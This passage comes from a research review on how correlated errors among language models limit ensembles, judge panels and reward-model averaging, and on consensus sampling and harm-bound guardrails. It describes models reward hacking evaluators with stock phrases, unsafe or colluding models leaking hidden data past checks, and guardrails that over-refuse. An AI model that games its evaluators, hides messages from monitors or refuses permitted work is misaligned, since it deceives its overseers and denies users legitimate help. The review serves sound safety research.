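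For language models, the best evidence about distribution shift comes from Hu and colleagues, who trained models on mathematics and tested them on science and general knowledge. The best version of their method, DIVER, averaged 58.8% on these tests, compared with 55.2% for a standard method adjusted to encourage exploration. In a separate experiment, they split a model's practice solutions into a more varied set and a less varied set, and trained one model on each. The model trained on the more varied set scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other subjects.

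These gains are in the accuracy of single answers, so they are better evidence for training on varied solutions than for keeping several policies to use after a shift. DIVER also did well on the other subjects when it had up to 32 attempts, but those tests are multiple-choice, and with four options, 32 random guesses would almost always include the right one.

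## Shared errors and how far they cancel the benefit

Averaging, voting and choosing from a repertoire all depend on alternatives that fail on different cases. Error correlation is the degree to which models go wrong on the same cases in the same way. When it is high, extra models add little. Most groups of language models that researchers have measured make strongly correlated errors.

### How correlation limits an average

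Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the limit for a panel of automated judges, and the same algebra applies to any average. Suppose J models each estimate a quantity. Their errors average zero and have the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error, ē, is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by J². There are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

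Var(ē) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²]/J² = σ²[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Independent models would have a variance of σ²/J. A correlated group therefore does only as well as a smaller group of independent models, whose size is the effective number of members:

J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Fifteen models count as about 1.2 independent ones if their correlation is 0.8, and about 4 if it is 0.2. As the number of models J grows, the variance tends to ρσ² and the effective number to 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.8 even an unlimited number of models counts as no more than 1.25 independent ones. The limit ρσ² is also the expression for the variance of a genotype in the bet-hedging model, where ρ was the correlation between the fortunes of individual plants.

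Voting on true-or-false questions has a similar limit, which Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive from a simple picture. Each model has a hidden score on every question, made up of a part that all models share and a part of its own, and it answers wrongly when the score falls below a threshold. If each model has accuracy a and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited number of models, combined in the best possible way, is

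Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Models that are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong together on 3% of questions at a correlation of 0.2, on 12% at 0.5 and on 17% at 0.8. In the last case, an infinite number of models removes less than a sixth of a single model's errors.

### How alike the errors of language models are

Two models that both miss a multiple-choice question may pick different wrong options. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often they pick the same one. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so shared training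 may not explain all of this agreement.

More accurate models had more similar errors. On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy share a wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Having the same developer adds only 2 points.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so plain agreement makes all good models look alike. The measure is

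(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

which is 0 for independent models and rises towards 1 as their answers coincide. The researchers also used the probabilities that models gave to each option and counted different wrong answers as disagreement. They divided 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. As models improve they make fewer errors, but the errors that remain are more alike.

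Forecasts of real events gave a higher figure. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and removing the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training left it about the same. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

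However, the correlation exaggerates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is 1 or 0 and is the same for every forecaster, so two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from earlier research and may not be comparable.

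Numerical estimates should suit averaging better than multiple-choice answers, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up. Fifteen open models answered 529 questions about 350 times each, and the researchers measured errors in powers of ten. They split each error into three parts:

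error = the model's overall bias + its bias on this question + random variation

Averaging answers from one model removes only the random variation, which was small. Bias on individual questions made up a median of 91% of the variance, so averaging 30 answers reduced a model's error by 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by at least 74%. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this accounted for only about a sixth of the question-level variance.

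Fortuna and Bertalanič then tried two ways to get more benefit from combining answers. Sampling more randomly made the answers more varied but changed the error of a team of ten by at most about 1%. Three-round debates, in which the models read one another's answers and revised their own, cut the spread within teams by 93% but left the bias on each question unchanged. These were small models that answered without extended reasoning, so larger ones might do better.

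Language models also grade the output of other models, and developers often combine several of these judges to avoid the quirks of one. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if they had erred independently. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

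Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and a model that differs from the majority on those pairs may have a defensible reading. But differences in how much people disagreed explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall. The table applies the effective-number formula to these groups.

| Group | Error correlation | Effective number | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
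| Three forecasting models (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Thirty estimates from one model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Thirty estimates from different models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

### When a vote loses to its best member

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* A majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5% on its own. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

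Shared errors only partly explain why the vote lost. The vote gave every model equal weight, although their accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. The average model scored 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of the 15 models. Manrique and colleagues also identified the best model by marking its answers, which a developer can't do without labels from the new conditions. A developer without those labels might reasonably prefer the vote to picking a single model.

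At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" answers that no vote can recover. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence for this, because 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

Most of these measurements come from ordinary benchmarks and do not show how correlation changes under distribution shift. One hint comes from the Colombian questions, where only one model was correct about a 2024 court ruling. The researchers suspect that the ruling was too recent to be in the models' training data. Models trained at about the same time are likely to go out of date together.

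Kohli's panel had the same problem as the Colombian one. It beat its best judge by 0.2 percentage points on the first set of sentence pairs but did 6.5 and 2.5 points worse than its best judge on two others. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even when the correct answers were used to set the weights.

A system that combines models by voting, or by routing each question to one of them, can only return an answer that at least one model gave. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that such a system therefore cannot be right on a question that every model gets wrong. If β is the share of such questions, the system's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. Correlations between pairs of models do not determine β.

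Three models can each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between the errors of any two, and all fail together on anywhere from 0% to 25% of questions. If their errors are fully independent, the rate is 12.5%. It rises to 25% if either exactly one model or all three are wrong on every question, and these four possible outcomes are equally likely. It falls to 0% if either exactly two models or none are wrong on every question, again with four equally likely outcomes.

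Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times the rate expected from their pairwise correlations. Because the count is small, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4. The models all failed on 12.7% of a set of difficult science questions that required written rather than multiple-choice answers. Models can therefore have a low average correlation and still all fail on some of the same questions, which are the ones where a hedge has to work.

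Even the gain that shared errors leave possible is hard to achieve. On a mixture of standard tests, the best of 15 models had an accuracy of 92.3%. Sending each question to a model that could answer it, when one existed, would have raised accuracy to 96.7%. Chen tested four routers that chose a model using only the question's wording, and none achieved more than 9% of that gain. One router, itself a language model, chose the best single model every time.

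The same problem arises when separate organisations each use a different model. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that use language models to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers made unrelated decisions, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Buying models from several suppliers therefore spreads the risk far less than it would if the models' errors were unrelated.

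### How optimisation magnifies a shared error

In the tests so far, nobody chose the questions to exploit the models' weaknesses. Training against a reward model is a harder test, because it shifts the answers toward whatever scores higher. The model being trained can raise its score by giving better answers or by reward hacking, which means finding answers that the reward model overrates. Using several reward models with different weaknesses should make reward hacking harder, but it doesn't help where they share the same weakness.

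Afrin and Shihab analyse the simplest kind of optimisation, in which a system generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from J judges. That answer is likely to be good, but it is also likely to be one that the judges overrate. If the average error has variance v and no unusually heavy tails, the expected overestimate is at most

√(2v ln K)

apart from any offset that affects all answers to a question equally. The table gives this bound for judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, in units of a single judge's standard deviation.

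| Judges | Best of 32 answers | Best of 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited | 1.9 | 2.6 |

A panel of unlimited size choosing from 1,000 answers has the same bound as a single judge choosing from 32. Searching through more answers can therefore cancel the whole benefit of a larger panel.

Training against a reward model can have a much stronger effect than picking from a list. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) studies the usual method, which maximises the reward r minus a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the original model. The best policy under this method multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ), so an error in the reward model that hardly matters when λ is large can dominate the result when λ is small. If the reward model overrates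 one type of answer by one point, the error alone multiplies the odds of that type by 2.7 when λ is 1, by 7.4 when λ is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that averaging n reward models reduces the damage at a rate of 1/√n. The proof assumes that the models' errors are independent and average to zero. If every model overrates the same type of answer by a point, so does the average, and the calculation above is unchanged.

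Experiments consistently show that ensembles help up to a point. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems and used five reward models to choose among them. Averaging the five models' scores raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over using one model. It also reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers. None of the more elaborate methods of combining the scores chose clearly better answers than averaging. Only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so no method could succeed on the rest.

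According to Afrin and Shihab's summary, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models gave better protection when their members already differed after pretraining, the long first stage of learning from general text. Differences that arose only in fine-tuning, the shorter stage that turns a language model into a reward model, helped less. Even the better ensembles had members with shared flaws, which training still exploited.

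Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model on school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. Its reward was the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. At first this worked almost as well as training with the correct answers, and accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

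The researchers then averaged the judgments of four evaluators from different developers, one of which was the model in training. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again because the model had found stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. The diverse panel delayed or softened the problem but did not remove it.

### Why a panel cannot reveal the error it shares

It would help to know when a panel has a common flaw, but its own scores cannot show this. Write the score that judge j gives an answer as

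score_j = quality + shared error + judge j's own error

Raising an answer's quality by some amount and lowering the judges' shared error by the same amount leaves every score unchanged. If three judges give an answer 7.8, 8.0 and 8.2, its quality may be 8 with no shared error, or 5 with a shared error of 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases.

Disagreement doesn't help, because it depends only on the judges' own errors. If the judges have no constant differences in how generously they score a question, the expected spread of their scores is

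σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

For a given size of individual error, the panel members' answers differ less as their errors become more correlated. Members who all made the same mistakes would agree perfectly. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and the majority of people disagreed with them on 9% of those. Nine independent judges with the same average accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

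Similarity also biases how models judge each other. A judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, so it tends to score models like itself too highly. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although they had scored 41% and 51% respectively on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Using a judge from another developer does not remove this bias if the two models make similar mistakes.

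Detecting a shared error therefore takes accurate information from outside the panel. If researchers use one stronger model as the standard of quality, all the judges appear to be wrong in the same direction whenever that model is wrong, so noise in the standard looks like an error they share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside standards solve this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. A real error of the panel then appears against both standards, while random noise in one does not systematically recur in the other.

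### What makes errors less alike

Using different models reduces shared errors more than asking one model repeatedly. In the Fermi tests, it lowered the error correlation from 0.91 to 0.59. Teams of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average of teams that each used only one of those models. Varying the instructions or the randomness of the output barely changed the effective number of Kohli's judges, which stayed between 2.0 and 2.5.

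Choosing models from different companies helps slightly, though the amount varies between studies. Chen found average correlations of 0.53 within a developer's family of models and 0.46 between families on one set of tests, but 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference. In the Colombian benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. These studies compare existing models, which differ in many ways at once, so they cannot isolate the effect of changing developer.

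Evidence is mixed on whether using different architectures reduces shared errors. On the larger leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, models with the same architecture shared a wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often than models with different architectures. This estimate controls for developer and accuracy, but models with the same architecture may also have similar training data. Goel and colleagues looked briefly at Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use, and concluded that switching to it may not be enough to increase diversity.

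Shared training data is the most obvious explanation for shared errors, since all the large developers train on much of the same public text. Researchers have barely tested this explanation. Spiro suggests that overlapping data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures could all contribute, but the forecasting study cannot separate their effects. The finding on reward models by Eisenstein and colleagues supports the idea that models have to differ from early in training. It doesn't isolate the effect of data, because two pretraining runs can differ even when they use the same text.

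A developer can also choose members for how well they complement one another. Turkmen and colleagues prove that picking the most accurate models is best when errors are independent, but not necessarily otherwise. Their method adds models one at a time, choosing whichever gives the most new information about the right answer. It beat picking by accuracy on medical questions, general-knowledge questions and film reviews. The method needs labelled examples, and a selection that works on those may not suit conditions after a shift.

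Diversity does not make up for weak members. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures of their models, and none clearly beat a team of only the most accurate model. Among five-model mixtures, the members' average accuracy predicted the team's error almost perfectly, and the correlation between their errors predicted almost none of it. Chen found that a diverse group did better than a group of similar answers, but only when the members were about equally good.

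A calculator, a program's test suite or a proof checker does not learn from text, so its result does not depend on how convincing an answer sounds. Verified answers from people can serve the same purpose. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long training run but showed the evaluator the true answers to some problems. Accuracy stayed stable with true answers for 10% of the problems and fell only slightly with 1%. One evaluator with a few verified answers was therefore more reliable than four evaluators with none.

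This is the most direct experimental evidence for any of these remedies, but it comes from one small model learning school mathematics, where every problem has a known answer. Open-ended tasks rarely have one. Afrin and Shihab tried two judges from different model families as outside standards. The judges' rankings agreed moderately on mathematics, with a correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so answers that one judge ranked highly tended to rank slightly lower with the other.

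## Using disagreement to stop, ask or act cautiously

Models with correlated errors still disagree on some cases, and a system can treat those disagreements as warnings. It consults the alternative policies without letting them act on their own. When they conflict, it declines to act or answer, or passes the decision to a person, which researchers call abstention. This suits tasks where one harmful action would be a disaster, because a single policy can block an action but can't take one alone. The drawback is that the system does less useful work, and stopping is sometimes dangerous too.

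### Answering only where several models agree

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give an algorithm for combining k generative models when some of them may be unsafe. They are mainly concerned with harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an image or a weakness planted in a long program. Developers choose s, the number of models they are willing to assume are safe, and R, the largest number of attempts. The algorithm then works as follows:

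1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws an answer from it.
2. It computes the probability that each of the k models gives to that answer.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the mean of the s lowest of those figures divided by the mean of all k.
4. If it rejects the answer, it starts again. After R rejections, it abstains.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If their probabilities for an answer are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, the two lowest average 0.15 and all three average 0.2, so the algorithm accepts the answer with probability 0.15/0.2, or 0.75. If the probabilities are 0.3, 0 and 0, the two lowest average zero and the algorithm never accepts. An answer that only one model would give is therefore always rejected, whether that model is malicious or is an honest one that alone found the best answer.

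The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. In one attempt, the chance of drawing a particular answer is the mean of its probabilities under all k models. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance leaves the mean of the s lowest probabilities, which cannot exceed the mean over the s safest models. Adding up over all unsafe answers and R attempts gives

chance of an unsafe answer ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

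If two of three models are safe, each with a one-in-a-million chance of giving an unsafe answer, and R is 10, the combined risk is at most 1 in 100,000, whatever the third model does. Picking one of the three at random could give an unsafe answer a third of the time. The combined method doesn't require anyone to know which models are safe or to define "unsafe" in advance.

How often the algorithm abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. Their overlap is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lowest probability any safe model gives that answer. Identical models have an overlap of 1. If each attempt succeeds with probability Z, the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, the chance that all R attempts fail. With three models, two of them safe and with an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, so the algorithm abstains at most 0.9^R of the time. Getting this below 1% takes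 44 attempts, which raises the limit on risk to 44 times the safe models' average. The limit on abstention also requires most of the models to be safe.

Kalai and colleagues tried the algorithm on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. The algorithm never returned one of those pictures. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. This was an easy test because the other two sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%.

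The guarantee covers one prompt at a time. With four attempts per prompt, an unsafe model can leak at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, in each answer. The hidden number was 67 bits long, so the limit prevents a model from leaking it in one answer but not across 29 answers. The algorithm also helps little against jailbreaks that work on most current models, because too few of the models are then safe on that prompt.

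Low overlap between the models' outputs is the biggest practical obstacle. Two honest models may phrase the same advice differently, and over a long text, small differences in wording or punctuation add up until neither model is likely to have written the other's version. Earlier experiments found little overlap even between models trained in the same way. The algorithm therefore needs models that fail in different ways but give similar good answers, which is easier for yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas than for essays. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest having one small, trusted model write the answer using hints from several larger ones.

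### What happens without abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes an extension, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that always gives an answer. It remembers the candidates it rejects. If every attempt fails, it takes the ones that came closest to acceptance and returns the candidate with the highest total probability under the models that favour it most. This changes the guarantee to

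risk ≤ R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the chance that the fallback answer is unsafe. The extra term becomes negligible with enough attempts, but it can be large when the models hardly overlap. If Z is 0.001 and R is 17, the system uses the fallback 98% of the time, so the risk is close to ρ.

The researchers tested both methods on simulated groups containing unsafe models. They report that the "safe rate", the share of requests answered by a safe model, rose from 20% to 83%. This measure counts every abstention as a failure, so the share of requests answered by unsafe models is 100% minus both the safe rate and the abstention rate.

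| Unsafe models | Method | Abstained | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the minority | Original | 71.8% | 20.4% | 7.8% |
| In the minority | Extension | 0% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Colluding | Original | 83.0% | 1.5% | 15.6% |
| Colluding | Extension | 0% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The extension is far more useful, but it returned about twice as many answers from unsafe models. Those answers are not necessarily all harmful, since an unsafe model can give the same ordinary reply as the safe models. The extension may be worth the extra risk for a chatbot that mostly handles harmless requests, but abstaining 72% of the time could still be better where one bad answer could be catastrophic.

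### Refusing when a plausible theory predicts harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use alternative hypotheses to estimate how dangerous an answer is, which consensus sampling does not do. They imagine a committee whose members each hold a different theory of the world. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the correct member is in the minority, the committee's average estimate of the risk may be too low. The highest estimate can't be too low, but relying on it could let a single implausible theory block everything. They therefore look for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic.

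A theory's plausibility here is its posterior probability, which combines how likely it seemed before the data with how well it fits the data. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing harm under a theory with a posterior of 0.9, and a 50% chance under another with a posterior of 0.1. The first version of the bound multiplies each theory's posterior by its estimate of harm, which gives 0.009 and 0.05. It then uses the estimate from the theory with the larger product, which is 50%. A system that refuses any action with a risk above 10% would therefore refuse this one, although the average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is 5.9%.

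This works once there is enough data for the true theory to have the highest posterior. The chosen theory's posterior times its estimate of harm is at least as large as the same product for the true theory. Since its posterior is no larger, its estimate of harm must be at least as high. The proof assumes the data are independent samples from one unchanging source, which distribution shift violates.

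A second version drops that assumption. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the sum of its own posterior and those ranked above it. With posteriors of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and α set to 0.05, it keeps the first three. The system refuses an action if any theory it has kept puts the risk above the threshold. If the true theory has prior probability P and α is below δP, it stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The true theory must describe the whole sequence of observations, including how conditions change.

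Keeping several theories also helps when the record of harm may be unreliable, as in the test with the diamond and its sensors. With a small enough α, a theory that predicts harm and one that predicts only what the sensors report both stay in the set while the sensors work. An agent that counts tampering as harm could then avoid ever tampering with the sensors.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated gambling machine with ten options. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the average payoffs, and any payoff above a certain level made the machine explode and ended the game. With α close to 0, the system refused almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it refused few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as a system that averaged the theories' estimates.

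A 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005 because there were 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. The test therefore shows that the bound can prevent harm, but not that it can do so while still allowing the agent many actions.

### The Scientist AI proposal

The harm bound is part of a larger proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) to build a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories from data, and another would use them to estimate the probability of an answer to any question. The Scientist AI would weigh all the plausible explanations, whereas ordinary training settles on one.

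One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail that checks another AI's actions before they take effect. It would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the chance that a proposed action would break the rule under at least one of them, and block the action if that chance was too high. The short-term plan is to adapt existing language models for this job. The longer-term plan is to train a system from scratch, because models that imitate people may also pick up human goals. Under the proposal, the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks.

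A guardrail with hidden goals could approve harmful actions on purpose. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that their training method is unlikely to produce one. Such a guardrail would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, but the training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. They prove an upper limit on the probability of producing such a guardrail, under assumptions about the training and about how rare dangerous predictors are.

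The proof does not cover unintentional errors from too little data or computing power, or dangers that the data do not reveal. These are the main problems under distribution shift, so the result gives more reason to trust the guardrail's motives but does not show that it would detect a new hazard.

Researchers have not yet tested a complete Scientist AI. LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to build it, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The closest recent evidence comes from other guardrails that predict the consequences of a language-model agent's actions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more on such predictions did not steadily improve safety. Blocking actions based on predictions could protect the agents, but the benefit varied between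 models and environments. It could also stop agents from completing their tasks, and it cost much more to run. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends using the Scientist AI's predictor alongside varied and partly independent controls, so that safety does not depend on the predictor alone.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent that stops can ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the CoinRun levels with a moved coin from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent had trained with the coin always at the right-hand end. When it asked for help, a second agent that had trained with the coin in varied places chose its next action.

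The researchers first had the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. With each of the five uncertainty measures they tried, the agent collected more coins than it did without help. But it mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the wall at the end of the level. It rarely asked when it met the coin in an unusual place, although the coin's position was what differed from training.

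An anomaly detector, which flags inputs unlike those seen in training, did better, especially when it used the agent's internal representation of the scene instead of the raw image. However, asking equally often at random moments did about as well as the best detector and clearly better than the measures of uncertainty. Asking at random probably helped because some questions came early in the level, before the agent had gone past the coin.

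To find out how much better an agent could do, the team trained two systems on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than asking at random. The system that was given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The system that was given only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, and tended to ask near ledges instead. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, so no detector that relied on its internal state could register that the coin had moved.

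This is a strong argument for keeping alternative hypotheses, if they are different enough. An agent whose only policy is "go right" has no conflicting policy when the coin appears in the middle, but one that also held the hypothesis "get the coin" would have a reason to ask. Methods such as DivDis and ACE aim to produce such pairs, whereas several agents trained in the ordinary way might all ignore the coin. Trinh and colleagues did not test disagreement between policies, so this remains a prediction.

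Later work by the same group found that a much simpler rule, asking for help after spending a long time on a level without finishing it, worked better than the detectors. That rule is useful when mistakes only waste time, but it doesn't prevent a first mistake that nobody can undo.

Asking for help can provably work even when some mistakes are permanent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) gives an algorithm that consults a mentor to avoid catastrophic errors. In this line of work, the agent's performance approaches the mentor's over time, while the rate at which it asks falls towards zero. The total number of questions can still grow. For example, an agent that asks √n questions in n steps asks 100 in the first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in the first million. The result describes long-run performance, and the agent can do only about as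 well as its mentor, who may be just as unprepared for a new situation.

Liaw and Plaut (2026) prove a similar result, under stronger assumptions, in *Learning When Not to Learn* for agents that have no mentor but can always take a safe fallback action. For language-model agents, even a plain instruction can help. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told agents that they could quit and should do so if they could not rule out bad consequences. Safety rose by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. The instruction needs no second model, so a system of diverse advisers should have to outperform it to justify the extra models.

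### What caution costs and where it fails

**The system may refuse too much.** Suppose an action gains 1 point if it goes well and loses 1,000 points if it causes harm. On average it is worth taking if the chance of harm is below about 1 in 1,000. A guardrail that uses this threshold but overestimates every risk tenfold will also block actions whose true chance of harm is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, even though they are worth taking. The harm bound overestimates risk by design, and Bengio and colleagues list limiting its excess caution as an open problem. They suggest letting a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would make theories that treat it as dangerous less plausible.

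Some unnecessary refusals are unavoidable. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones, if "dangerous" is defined by what a program does. The theorem covers all possible programs and does not establish how many safe ones a guardrail must block. Developers can reduce unnecessary refusals by limiting an agent to programs that are easy to check. They can also send doubtful cases to a person, but an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day and flags 1% of them creates 100 daily reviews.

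**Stopping may not be safe.** Consensus sampling treats abstention as harmless by definition. If 1% of abstentions cause harm and the system abstains on 37% of requests, abstaining would cause harm on 0.37% of requests, far more than a one-in-a-million risk from the answers themselves. A system that controls a patient's breathing, like the car in fast traffic, may have no harmless way to stop.

The 2026 version of the Scientist AI partly deals with this by withholding an answer only if answering would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set amount compared with withholding it. If withholding carries a 1% risk, the increase is about 0.7 when answering carries a 2% risk and about 2.4 when it carries a 10% risk. The comparison is sensible, but it requires a good estimate of what happens after the system stops, which may be just as uncertain in new conditions. Designers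 can also prepare a fallback, such as slowing down and pulling over, and test it separately.

**The right hypothesis may be missing.** The harm bound applies only if the true theory had some probability at the start. If it had none, the posterior concentrates on the theories that best fit the data overall, which may all be wrong about the one rare event that matters. Advisers that share an error also give no warning, because they agree just as they would if they were right. A theory that is right about the harm but wrong about much else could still prevent an accident, but the proofs do not cover that case. Bengio and colleagues hope to extend the bounds to partial explanations, much as a cautious person imagines what could go wrong without modelling the whole world.

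**The calculation may require too much computation.** The gambling machine had only 1,024 theories, so a computer could check them all. With 100 yes-or-no features instead of ten, there would be about 10³⁰. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues accept that exact calculation is intractable and suggest training a neural network to approximate the answers, which moves most of the computation from use to training. So far, researchers have tried such methods only on short theories in narrow fields. Finding the most pessimistic plausible theory is even harder, because the system has to search for it while the agent waits.

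An approximation also brings back the problem of reward hacking, because an agent that searches for actions the guardrail will approve may find ones whose risk the network underestimates. Consensus sampling takes much less computation, since four attempts with three models require at most four generated answers and twelve probability calculations. But it takes so little only because it doesn't predict the consequences of an answer.

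## What diversity costs in predictability and oversight

Each additional policy that can act on its own gives the developer more to test, and the policies meant for the rarest conditions are the hardest to check.

### Testing a policy that rarely runs

Suppose a policy fails in a share p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring that chance down to 5%, testers need about

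n = 3/p

tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 cases. If a system can select any of 20 policies, each one needs its own 3,000 tests, or 60,000 in all.

If the system picks among its 20 policies at random and equally often, testers can treat it as a single system and stop after 3,000 tests. But those tests put an upper bound only on the average failure rate, so one policy could fail in up to 2% of cases if the other 19 never failed.

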